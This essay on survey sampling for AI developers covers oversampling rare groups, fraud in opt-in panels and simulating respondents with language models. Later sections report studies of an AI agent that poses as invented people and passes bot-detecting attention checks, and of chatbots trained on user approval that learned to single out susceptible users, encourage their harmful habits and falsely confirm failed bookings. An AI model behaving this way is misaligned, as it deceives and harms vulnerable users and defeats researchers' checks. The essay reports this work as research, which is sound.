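In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 200 × 0.1² + 800 × 1.225², or 1,202.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,202.5, or about 832. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, give an equivalent formula that divides the sample size by a "design effect" of one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Here the design effect is 1.2025, and 1,000 / 1.2025 is also about 832. *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* applies this formula when combining face-to-face and telephone samples from Indonesia.

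| Group members among 1,000 | Margin for the group | Weight on a member's answer | Effective sample size for the population | Margin for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9 points | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 0.2 | 934 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 0.1 | 832 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 0.04 | 520 | 4.3 points |

Recruiting 200 members instead of 20 cuts the group's margin of error by 15 percentage points and adds a third of a point to the population's. Most developers should accept that tradeoff if they care about the group at all. At 500 members the tradeoff is much worse. The developer with the distress question recruits 300 people who have seriously considered suicide, where chance would supply 49. This reduces the group's margin of error from 14 points to under 6, but the 1,000 responses then estimate the population's views only as precisely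 as a random sample of about 769.

The loss arises because the developer interviews 180 fewer people from the other 98%. If it can afford to keep all 980 of them and add 180 members of the small group, the effective sample size rises from 1,000 to 1,018. The 180 extra interviews therefore improve the population estimate only as much as 18 ordinary ones would.

Kish's formula can mislead when some people's answers vary much more than others'. Zipf and Valliant demonstrate this with 50 psychiatric hospitals, which they sampled with probability proportional to their number of beds in order to estimate total spending. It makes sense to sample large hospitals heavily because they account for much of the spending and differ most from one another. Yet Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.26, which means the sample is only as precise as a simple random sample of eight hospitals. A formula that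 uses the link between beds and spending gives 0.71, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 70.

Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that the formula also ignores bias. Without weights, the sample would keep its full nominal size of 1,000 but give a precise estimate of 40% when the truth is 31%. A developer may make this mistake by training a model directly on the unweighted answers.

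### Estimating what everyone thinks

If the population average is all the developer wants, it should recruit extra members only to the extent that their answers vary more than other people's. Neyman showed that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its spread. With a total sample of n, the number to take from group h is

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / ΣNₖSₖ

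where Nₕ is the number of people in the group and Sₕ is the standard deviation of their answers, a measure of how much they differ from one another. The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups. An extra interview is most useful in a group that is large or divided, and each interview there is less useful than the one before. Neyman's rule stops at the point where one more interview would help equally in every group.

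If a group makes up 2% of the population and its answers have three times the standard deviation of everyone else's, its share of the sample should be 0.02 × 3 / (0.02 × 3 + 0.98), or 5.8%. In a sample of 1,000, the developer would recruit 58 members instead of 20. This would reduce the variance of its estimate by about 7%, as much as adding about 72 people to a proportional sample. If 200 of the 1,000 were members, the variance would be 5% higher than with the proportional sample.

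A threefold difference in spread is already large for a yes-or-no question. If the group is evenly split, everyone else has to be split about 97 to 3. To justify including 200 group members in a sample of 1,000, the group's answers would have to be about 12 times as spread out as everyone else's, which means that only one person in 600 outside the group disagrees with the rest. People may be that close to unanimous on a few questions, but a developer would hardly need a survey to settle those.

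The case for oversampling weakens further when members of the small group cost more to recruit. Kalton and Anderson use a version of the rule that divides each group's share by the square root of the cost per person. If each member of the small group costs nine times as much to reach as anyone else, the group's share of the sample falls from 5.8% back to 2%.

The one exception is when people outside the group do not vary at all on what is being measured. Kalton and Anderson give the example of estimating the average cost of treating hearing defects across a whole population, where everyone without a defect contributes zero. Under Neyman's rule, the entire sample should then come from inside the group, provided the researchers already know how large the group is. A developer is in a similar position if it wants to know how often its chatbot tells users with an eating disorder how to hide it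 from their families. Users without an eating disorder have nothing to report, so interviewing more of them would not help.

Researchers often have no list of the group's members, so they can only oversample places where members are concentrated. Kalton and Anderson calculate how much this improves estimates of how common a condition is. Suppose 5% of the population has the condition, and one district containing a tenth of the population has a rate of 20%. Sampling that district at the best possible rate reduces the variance of the estimate by only 10%, because most people with the condition live elsewhere. The reduction is large only if nearly everyone with the condition lives in the district.

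Surveys also usually include many questions, and how much a group's members disagree can vary from one question to the next. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can make an estimate less precise than proportional sampling would, and advised sampling groups in proportion to their size when researchers cannot tell in advance which characteristics they will study. Tam (2026), in *More with Less*, criticises statistical offices that calculate Neyman's allocation separately for each variable and then use the largest resulting sample size for each group, which wastes money and still does not guarantee precision everywhere.

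Moderate oversampling does little harm. In the example with the threefold spread, the developer could recruit 100 members, nearly twice the ideal number, and still estimate the population average better than with a proportional sample. It would also halve its margin of error for the group. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) treats how much to oversample as the main question when a survey must describe both small groups and the total population, and researchers can identify the groups' members in advance. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* reports that INSEE, France's statistics office, has tried a compromise between competing allocations in its labour cost survey.

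### Discovering a concern

All of this assumes that the developer knows what to ask. If it doesn't know that a problem exists, it needs someone in the sample to bring the problem up, and the margin of error is irrelevant. If a share p of people hold a concern, a random sample of n people includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 1 person in 200 worries that a chatbot's record of a crisis could be used against them in a custody dispute. A random sample of 100 people has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ chance of including someone with this worry, or 39%. Suppose also that everyone who has it belongs to a group making up 5% of the population, so that 1 member in 10 has it. A random sample of 30 members then has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ chance of including someone with the worry, or 96%. A random sample of the general population would need about 630 people to reach the same chance.

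This works only if the developer picks the right group. If the group's members are no more likely than anyone else to have the worry, a developer that recruits 30 of them has a 14% chance of including someone who has it. A developer that is unsure can recruit 70 people from the general population and 30 from the group. Its chance is then 97% if it chose the right group and 39% if the group is no different from the general population, the same as with 100 random people.

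Someone who holds a concern must also be willing to mention it. If only half would, the 96% chance of hearing it falls to 79%. Thirty members of one support group, who have heard one another's stories, will probably raise a narrower range of concerns than 30 strangers. Developers also have many concerns to find. If there are ten, each with an independent 96% chance of coming up, the chance of hearing all ten is about 65%.

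Qualitative researchers, who study small numbers of people in depth, have long recruited this way. In what they call purposive sampling, they choose people for what they can reveal about a subject. *The use of purposeful sampling in a qualitative evidence synthesis* lists 16 types that the methodologist Patton described. Extreme or deviant case sampling selects highly unusual cases, such as a user whom a chatbot persuaded to stop taking their medication. Intensity sampling selects people who show the phenomenon strongly but not to an extreme, such as someone who talks to a chatbot about their illness every night. Maximum variation sampling selects people who differ from one another as much as possible.

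*The varieties of contemplative experience* used deviant case sampling to study distressing meditation experiences, which people seldom report, among Western Buddhists. The researchers began with experienced teachers from respected meditation centres, who could describe both their own experiences and their students'. Some teachers passed on the study's contact details to students who had run into difficulties, and many of those students told other meditators about the study. The researchers also balanced the sample by gender and Buddhist tradition. In a random sample of meditators, most interviewees would have had no such difficulties to describe.

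But the sample can't be used to estimate how common the trouble is. The students were included because they had notable or difficult experiences, so the share reporting distress mostly depends on how the researchers searched. Similarly, suppose a developer interviews 30 people harmed by chatbots and finds that 20 had been using one late at night. That may be a good reason to look into late-night use, but it does not mean that two-thirds of harm happens then, or that late-night use is dangerous, since most harmless conversations might also happen late at night.

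Qualitative researchers generalise in a different sense, often by connecting a few known cases to a theory, as *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health* explains. If one former patient says that a chatbot's list of warning signs sounded like the questions staff asked before detaining them, a developer can reasonably expect the list to alarm other people who have been detained. The developer has learned why the list can alarm people, but still doesn't know how many users it affects.

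It is hard to know when to stop recruiting. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* advises researchers to interview a few people, perhaps five, analyse the results, and then look for the kinds of people still missing. They stop at "saturation", when further interviews bring nothing new. Yet if each new person has a 1 in 10 chance of raising something the researchers have not heard, five interviews in a row will bring nothing new 59% of the time, so five such interviews are poor evidence of saturation. Even if 30 randomly chosen members of the group never mention a concern, nearly one in ten of the group could still hold it.

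Choosing talkative participants can also hide concerns. *African Primary Care Research* recommends people who are known for their opinions and unafraid to voice them, and suggests seeking out a controversial figure to draw out divergent views. Outspoken people do give informative interviews, but a developer who recruited this way to ask about psychiatric crises would hear from campaigners and miss people who have told nobody about theirs. Their reasons for staying silent may be what a chatbot most needs to handle well.

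A developer that needs to know how common a concern is can follow up with a second, random sample. *Research in action* describes a similar sequence for studying hospitals with exceptional results. Researchers first choose hospitals purposively, including enough of the best performers, and interview people there until no new hypotheses emerge. They then test the hypotheses on a large representative sample. If 1 person in 200 holds a concern, a random survey of 1,000 people would find about five who do. That would show that the concern is rare, though the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 90.

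### Measuring how a trait relates to a value

Sometimes a developer wants to know whether people with more of some trait want different things. In the simplest case, the developer compares a group with everyone else. If a sample of 1,000 people includes 20 group members, the difference between the two sides' answers to a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 200 members the margin is under 8 points, and with 500 it is just over 6. If the comparison is the only aim, an even split is best, however small the group is in the population.

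Other traits come in degrees. Suppose the developer gives people a questionnaire that scores their distrust of institutions, then asks how strongly they oppose alerts to a third party. It fits a straight line to the results, and the slope b is the change in opposition that goes with one more point of distrust. The standard error of the slope, its typical error from sampling alone, is

SE(b) = σ / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

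where xᵢ is each person's distrust score, x̄ is the average score, and σ is the typical distance of people's answers from the line. The further people's scores lie from the average, the larger the sum and the smaller the error. Two people at opposite ends of the scale thus say more about the slope than two in the middle. Neyman, who generally distrusted hand-picked samples, accepted this as one of the exceptions.

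Psychologists call sampling only the two ends of a trait the extreme groups approach. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) examine its benefits in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*. For a trait that follows a bell curve, it strengthens the signal in a test for a relationship by a factor of √(1 + xh/p), where p is the share of people in each end, x is the cut-off in standard deviations, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. If the developer samples the top and bottom quarters, the factor is √(1 + 0.674 × 0.318 / 0.25), or about 1.36. A hundred people chosen this way give as much information about the slope as 186 chosen at random.

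If the relationship is a straight line, the slope remains unbiased, but standardised measures are distorted because they depend on how varied the sample is. A correlation of 0.30 in the population becomes about 0.39 among people from the top and bottom quarters, and the share of variation in opinion that distrust seems to explain rises from 9% to more than 15%. A developer that reported the higher percentage would exaggerate how much distrust matters among its users. In the simulations in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, sampling the ends inflated nonzero correlations but left a true correlation of zero at zero.

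Sampling only the two ends of a range can also miss real differences. Suppose 60% of very trusting people want alerts because they expect help to arrive, and 60% of very distrustful people want them because they fear the company would otherwise do nothing. Only 20% of people in the middle want them. A developer that samples only the two ends will find no difference and conclude that trust is irrelevant. Preacher and colleagues advise against the method unless researchers have good grounds to expect a straight-line relationship. Researchers seldom have such grounds when they know little about a group.

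Extreme scores are also unstable. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people taking the same test twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two results, which is high for a psychological test. Of those in the top or bottom quarter the first time, about 24% had moved out of that quarter the second time, and 31% had when the correlation was 0.80. Some of the people a developer recruits as extremely distrustful will have scored that way only because they filled in the questionnaire on a bad day.

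*Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) concludes that the approach is probably best suited to pilot studies, where researchers want to spot a promising trend in a small sample. For most developers, a safer option is a milder version that recruits extra people from both ends but keeps a reasonable number from the middle, so that a curved relationship would be visible. Preacher and colleagues note that this kind of oversampling also helps detect interactions, such as whether distrust matters more among people who cannot afford a therapist, although it too inflates the share of variation explained.

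### Selecting people by their opinions

People recruited for a shared trait can still differ in their opinions. If a developer instead recruits people for the opinion it wants to measure, it sets the split in advance. For example, a sample of 100 supporters of alerts and 100 opponents will be evenly divided whatever the public thinks.

Recruiting people based on their opinions can also distort how strongly those opinions appear to be related to other traits. Suppose distrust and opposition to alerts both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations, and one extra unit of distrust goes with 0.30 extra units of opposition. If the developer recruits only from the quarter of people most opposed to alerts and the quarter most in favour, it will find a slope of about 0.52, which makes distrust look very important. Opposition varies little within the most opposed quarter, so recruiting only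 from that group will give a slope of about 0.08 and make distrust look almost irrelevant.

Weighting can correct for oversampling if everyone had a known chance of being selected. A developer that invites people with strong opinions at five times the usual rate can count each of their answers one-fifth as much. Weighting doesn't work if people with moderate opinions had no chance of being selected, or if the developer recruited the angriest posters on a user forum. Those posters may well describe a fault the developer had missed, but to learn how many users share their anger, the developer has to ask people who never post.

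## Can rare respondents be found, verified or simulated?

The cheapest way to find people with a rare experience is to ask everyone on an opt-in panel whether they have had it. Suppose a developer wants to survey people who have spent time on a locked psychiatric ward, and 100 of the panel's 10,000 members have. All 100 say yes. If 3% of the other 9,900 also say yes, because they want the paid survey that follows or misread the question, there are 297 false claims, and only about a quarter of the 397 people who said yes have been on such a ward.

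If p is the group's share of the panel and f is the share of other members who falsely claim to belong, the genuine share of claimants is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not depend on the number of people recruited, so a developer that surveys 4,000 claimants instead of 400 gets the same mixture, with a smaller margin of error around the wrong answer. The formula also assumes that every genuine member says yes. If half of them keep quiet, the genuine share falls to 14%. The same 3% would hardly matter for a common group, because if half the panel belonged to it, 97% of claimants would be genuine.

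The size of the error depends on how the impostors answer. Suppose again that 80% of former patients and 30% of everyone else want a certain safeguard. If the impostors give their own opinions, measured support among former patients will be 43%. If they click "yes" to everything, it will be 95%. Weighting can't fix this because the developer doesn't know which respondents are impostors.

Bell and Gift (2022) had worse results in *Fraud in Online Surveys*. They paid a well-known market research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army, and judged 81.8% of the responses invalid. About 43% of respondents failed a question about saluting, which recruits learn in basic training. Another 35.5% passed but described careers that federal law or Army rules make impossible. Respondents also seemed to learn how to pass the saluting question. At first, a wrong answer ended the survey immediately,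 and partway through the first round the share who passed but described an impossible career jumped from 15% to 66%. In the second round, the researchers let people who failed continue for a while so that they couldn't tell which question had disqualified them, and the failure rate rose from 31% to 63%. About 7% of Americans have served in the military, so this group was not especially rare.

### Errors in opt-in panels

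In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero, but 12% of respondents under 30 said they had one, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic and 2% of those who did not.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three opt-in samples and three panels recruited by random sampling, each with about 5,000 respondents, by comparing their answers to the same questions with reliable government figures on 25 subjects. On average, the opt-in estimates were off by 2.6 percentage points for people aged 65 and over, 11.2 for adults under 30, and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. The randomly recruited panels were off by less than four points for the last two groups.

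Pew's researchers think that people who lie in surveys often claim to be young or Hispanic. People who really are young or Hispanic are probably no more dishonest than anyone else. Only 0.1% of American adults had received at least three of four government benefits in the previous year, but 15% to 18% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they had. Some of these respondents may click "yes" whatever the question is. Others may be guessing what the researchers want. For example, they may suspect that answering "no" to a question about vaping will end the survey and lose them the payment. Pew did not design the study to test these motives, but a developer that asks "Have you ever been in a psychiatric hospital?" and pays only those who say yes creates the same incentive to say yes.

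False answers distort survey results most when the opinion is rare as well as the group. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and found 3%. A developer that finds a startling opinion among self-described psychiatric patients should therefore look for it in a second sample before training a model on it.

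In a large existing survey, nobody was paid for claiming to belong to a rare group, but Soler warns in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* that weights which make the whole sample representative do not necessarily do so for a small group inside it. The Cooperative Election Study, an American academic survey, had 5,157 respondents in 2024 who said they had given blood in the past year. Men made up 53% of the survey's blood donors, compared with 46% in the blood centres' own figures. When Soler reweighted federal employees to match official data on their age, sex, race, education and location, their estimated Democratic vote rose from 48% to 57%. Such reweighting requires reliable figures on who belongs to the group. Personnel records provide these for federal employees, but nobody has similar figures for people whom a chatbot has talked out of taking their medication.

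### AI agents that take surveys

Impostors in online surveys can now be software. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that completes surveys by itself. It passes each question to a language model, which answers as an invented person of a given age, race, education and income and keeps track of its earlier answers. The program also imitates a person's mouse movements, reading speed and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents and bots. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also adjusted its answers to the invented person's education, naming state capitals correctly 95.5% of the time when posing as a postgraduate and 30% when posing as a high-school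 dropout.

Westwood tested the program on purpose-built surveys, not inside a commercial panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent on a real panel would also need a credible account history and have to pass device and behaviour checks across many surveys. They add that nobody can reproduce the results because Westwood withheld the code. One of these critics works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it.

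Estimates of how common AI agents are in online surveys differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% on any other platform. Most of the detected agents looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot check, as Westwood told Retraction Watch. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that 6% to 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the gap between the studies may come from people who consult a chatbot while answering, since they could fail a test designed to catch agents.

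*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 survey submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Over half of the assisted submissions included help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference, the kind of answer value elicitation depends on. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment.

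A rate of 1% is less reassuring for a survey of a rare group than for one of the general public. If agents make up 1% of a panel and all claim to have been on a locked ward, there will be about as many of them as genuine former patients. Agents are also getting cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three freely available models on a single computer, where each completed survey cost only the electricity. No single check caught all nine agents they tested. The agents' written answers differed most from people's, so a developer should keep some open questions even when it only needs ratings.

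For now, most bad answers seem to come from people rather than bots. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, and colleagues investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data. When they showed the account holders pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% gave the Indian English name, and video interviews confirmed that people were behind the accounts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026), the team also found social networks where people share tips for getting into surveys and sell worker accounts.

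### Checking a claim

Testing claimants raises the share who are genuine. If 90% of genuine former patients and 20% of impostors pass, the genuine share in the opening example rises from 25% to 60%. A second, independent test with the same pass rates raises it to 87%, but the developer will have turned away 19 of the 100 genuine members, and those 19 will differ systematically from the members who passed. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by an American research organisation, warns that strict checks can wrongly flag people whose attention lapses, who are unused to computers or who answer in unusual ways. Many people recovering from a psychiatric crisis fit at least one of those descriptions.

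It is also hard to write a good test. Soldiers learn things in training that few civilians know, but anyone can look up the symptoms of psychosis, and a language model can already list them. Symptom questionnaires may not help much. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, draws on an experiment in which 39 uninjured students were told that faking an injury would earn them a tuition discount. They and 69 injured students completed a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms. A classifier could not distinguish the fakers from injured students with the same total scores, although there were few such students to compare them with.

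Trap questions catch people who say yes to anything. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports Pew's test of three screening methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents. When asked whether they had visited the International Space Station, 10% said yes. Four such questions flagged 18% of the sample, and removing those respondents cut the share who said yes to at least ten of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. Trap questions work less well against a careful liar who claims only one rare experience.

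Proof of identity performed worse. Mercer also tried keeping only people whose name and address matched a register of voters. About half the respondents refused to give those details. Of those who refused, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave them, so matching left the sample with a higher share of indiscriminate yes-sayers. CloudResearch requires panel members to show government identification and take a matching selfie. This should deter people from running many accounts, but it does not show whether someone has been on a locked ward.

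A doctor's letter could show that someone belongs to the group, or at least confirm a diagnosis. Requiring one would exclude people who have never been diagnosed, including many who never reach treatment, and some scholars reject diagnosis as a test of membership altogether. People with a diagnosis would have to reveal it to an AI company or its contractor, though they may have hidden it from their employer. If half of Mercer's respondents would not give an address, many honest patients would presumably refuse to share a medical letter. A clinic or peer-support group could instead vouch for participants without passing on their names, but only for people it knows.

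### Other ways to find people

| Route | How it works | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random screening | Contact random addresses and survey everyone who qualifies | People in institutions or without an address, and those who won't tell a stranger |
| Lists | Contact people from patient registers or commercial databases | People whom the list's compiler never recorded |
| Community organisations | Recruit through charities, support groups or places of worship | People who belong to no organisation or have fallen out with one |
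| Respondent-driven sampling | Pay participants to recruit others they know | People who know no other members |

Random screening is the most rigorous of these and by far the most expensive. To find 200 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, a developer would need to complete about 20,000 screening interviews and contact many more people, because most would not reply. Concentrating on particular neighbourhoods would save little, because people who have been through a psychiatric crisis do not cluster geographically as some ethnic groups do. Respondents have less reason to lie than those on an opt-in panel, because they cannot volunteer for a random sample or sign up repeatedly.

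Lists are cheaper but can be badly skewed. In its 2022–23 survey of Asian Americans, Pew Research Center drew some respondents from lists of people with Asian surnames and others from random addresses. Of those from the lists, 24% were born in the United States, compared with 31% of the random sample and 30% of all Asian Americans. The lists also missed many young adults, who move often and have short credit histories. A hospital's list of former patients would instead be biased towards people who were admitted.

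Community organisations can reach people who would ignore a technology company, and their staff may know who is well enough to take part. But members of an organisation tend to share its outlook. Pew compares this to surveying churchgoers about abortion, where the answers lean towards the church's position. A developer that recruits through both a charity that campaigns against forced treatment and one that represents patients' families will at least see how much the choice of organisation affects the answers.

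In respondent-driven sampling, participants invite people they know, so a developer can reach people who aren't members of any organisation. Researchers can give less weight to participants with many contacts, who are more likely to be invited, but weighting can't add people who have no contacts in the group. This is a serious flaw for research on chatbots, since some people confide in a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell. Paying participants to recruit friends also gives them a reason to vouch for friends who don't qualify, on top of any they already have.

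Pew often combines methods, using a list to find members of a group cheaply and a random sample to reach those not on it. A developer could do the same on a smaller scale. Two hundred patients from clinics and support groups could describe their concerns in detail, and even 20 from a random sample would give some warning if patients outside those organisations have very different concerns.

### Letting a language model play the missing people

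A developer that cannot reach former patients could ask a language model to answer as one. Simulated respondents cost almost nothing, and the questions cannot distress them.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities, including women, Black men, people with impaired vision and people with attention deficit disorders. For questions such as what life is like for members of a group, they collected answers from members and from outsiders imitating them, then measured which set the models' answers resembled more. When the models answered as someone with impaired vision, their answers on these questions were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons. One model, answering a question about immigration in that role, began with the caveat that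 it might be unable to see what happens at the border with Mexico.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the training data. Writers rarely state their own identity, so text that mentions blind people is often written by sighted people. They also found that the models' answers varied too little within each group, which they call flattening. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely next words, and the most likely answer is seldom one that only a minority of the group would give. Making the models' word choices more random helped, but the answers still varied too little. The models tested date from 2023. On rating tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, the researchers found little sign that models sounded like outsiders, but they tested those tasks only for race and gender, so they have no result for disabled annotators.

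*The Average Patient* had 17 newer models complete standard mental health questionnaires as patients with mild to severe symptoms, and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. Real people reach a given total in different ways. One sleeps badly and has lost interest in everything, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate. The models usually reported a moderate amount of nearly every symptom. On the main depression questionnaire, they answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of questions, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. Across the questionnaires, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients. Even the students who faked an injury gave a more realistic mix of answers than the models did.

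The researchers explain the sameness with a limit from information theory:

H(X) ≤ I(P; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | P)

Here X is a completed questionnaire, P is the description of the patient given to the model, and Xₖ is the answer to question k. H measures how much something varies, in bits, and I(P; X) measures how much the description affects the answers. Simulated patients can therefore differ only because their descriptions differ or because the model answers individual questions at random. A description that names one of four levels of severity supplies at most two bits, enough to distinguish four kinds of patient. Adding randomness makes the answers more varied, but it scrambles the way real symptoms occur together.

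Larger models and longer reasoning only partly fixed the problem, though the study did not include the strongest models available when it appeared. Giving the model a real person's symptoms and asking it to put them into words worked best, restoring half to two-thirds of the missing variation in simulated interviews. Developers need data from real patients to do this, so they can use the method to extend a sample but not to replace it.

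A model that gives depressed people nearly identical symptoms would probably not give them suitably varied opinions about chatbots, though these questionnaires measure only symptoms and a model could in principle imitate opinions better. Simulated depression patients also talk differently from real ones. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares the two and reports that the simulated patients' replies were too long and used too wide a vocabulary. Smaller models were sometimes closer to real patients than larger ones.

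*NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a narrower use of simulation, a tool that helps interface designers think about cognitive differences. A language model turns the designers' assumptions about a user into explicit rules, which the designers can edit and apply to a fixed task to see what follows. Its creators say that the tool does not speak for neurodivergent people or replace their participation. Wang and colleagues also accept that simulated respondents may be useful in pilot studies, or where the material could distress real participants. A developer could use them to find confusing questions before taking a survey to a hospital.

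A model might also suggest concerns the developer has overlooked, but the developer would still have to ask former patients whether they share them.

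## Do people at the margins reveal faults that others miss?

Recruiting and verifying former patients is slow and expensive, so a developer needs some reason to expect that they will report faults other people would not. The usual reason comes from engineering, where testers overload a bridge or a server to find out where it fails. The argument is that developers should seek out people far from the average because a system fails first for them, they notice the failure, and repairs made for them help others too.

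Jutta Treviranus, of OCAD University in Toronto, calls disabled people "the stress testers of our systems" in her talk *We Count*. She imagines everyone's needs as dots on a chart. About 80% of the dots are clustered in a small area in the middle, and the rest are scattered around it, far from one another. The 80% figure is illustrative and was not measured. Products and predictions work well for people in the middle, less well for those further out, and not at all for those at the edge.

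Treviranus's main example comes from tests she ran in 2015 on several machine learning models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them with the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model would have driven on and hit her friend. The developers told Treviranus to come back once the models had been trained on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she retested them, they produced the same result with greater confidence, because they had learned from the new data that wheelchairs move forwards.

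This should worry a developer who plans to oversample disabled people as a single category. The developers of the vehicle models added data about typical wheelchair users, which made the models worse at handling the unusual one.

Afsaneh Rigot, who documents how police use technology against queer people, calls her approach Design from the Margins. *Don't Call Us Edge Cases* (Belfer Center, 2022) describes her work through the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 with LGBTQ communities in the Middle East and North Africa, where police searched people's phones for evidence. The research led the dating app Grindr to let users disguise its icon as a calculator or calendar, which could get them through an initial search. At first the feature was fully available only in high-risk countries, but it proved so popular that Grindr made it free worldwide.

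Treviranus looks for people far from the average, while Rigot looks for people in danger, who may be ordinary in other ways. A gay man in Cairo may use his phone as a gay man in Chicago does, and the only difference may be what happens if a policeman sees it. Rigot also thinks companies owe such users protection as a matter of justice, whether or not anyone else benefits.

### Harm that falls on a few users

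Training can produce a chatbot that harms only a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. A second model decided whether each user would give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the first model on these ratings over several rounds.

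In one setting, the chatbot played a therapist to simulated users tempted by, for example, drugs or theft. Most approved of sensible advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The background notes for this susceptible group included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes did not describe the users as gullible.

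An average over all users would hardly reveal this, since 98% of conversations would look fine. Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal it either. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as before, probably because the questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Mixing in general safety data did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead.

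Later work found that the danger depends heavily on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three settings adapted from the earlier study and measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more in the other two settings, where a general chatbot gave advice or discussed politics (0.81 and 0.72). In one example, a would-be fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replied, "Go for it!" It gave much better advice to a cautious new parent who asked about smoking to relieve stress.

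To find out why the pattern reversed, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually changed the advice setting to resemble therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only after the researchers also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed signs of it from the users' writing style. Larger models seem to be better both at respecting an explicit warning and at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked did not predict which models would behave harmfully, and neither did the models' behaviour before training.

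Neither study involved real users, and both used models far smaller than current commercial models. Eshuijs and colleagues also made half of their simulated users susceptible, so they did not retest whether 2% is enough. Still, if a harmful reply earns approval from a few people the model can recognise, training rewards the model for giving that reply only to them.

Other faults affect all users. When Williams and colleagues' chatbot falsely confirmed bookings that had failed, no user, gullible or not, could see the failure. A developer could find that fault with any sample of users, as long as someone checked the bookings.

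### Whether they notice

Williams and colleagues defined the susceptible users in the therapy experiment as those who gave the harmful replies a thumbs-up. If a developer recruited more such people and trained a chatbot on their ratings, the training would reward harmful replies more often. People can also approve of advice whose bad effects appear only later, so someone who followed a chatbot's encouragement last year and regrets it may be a better guide than someone who is enjoying it now.

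To show that people at the margins notice faults that others miss, researchers need to give both groups the same material. Several projects that developers might cite in support did not do this.

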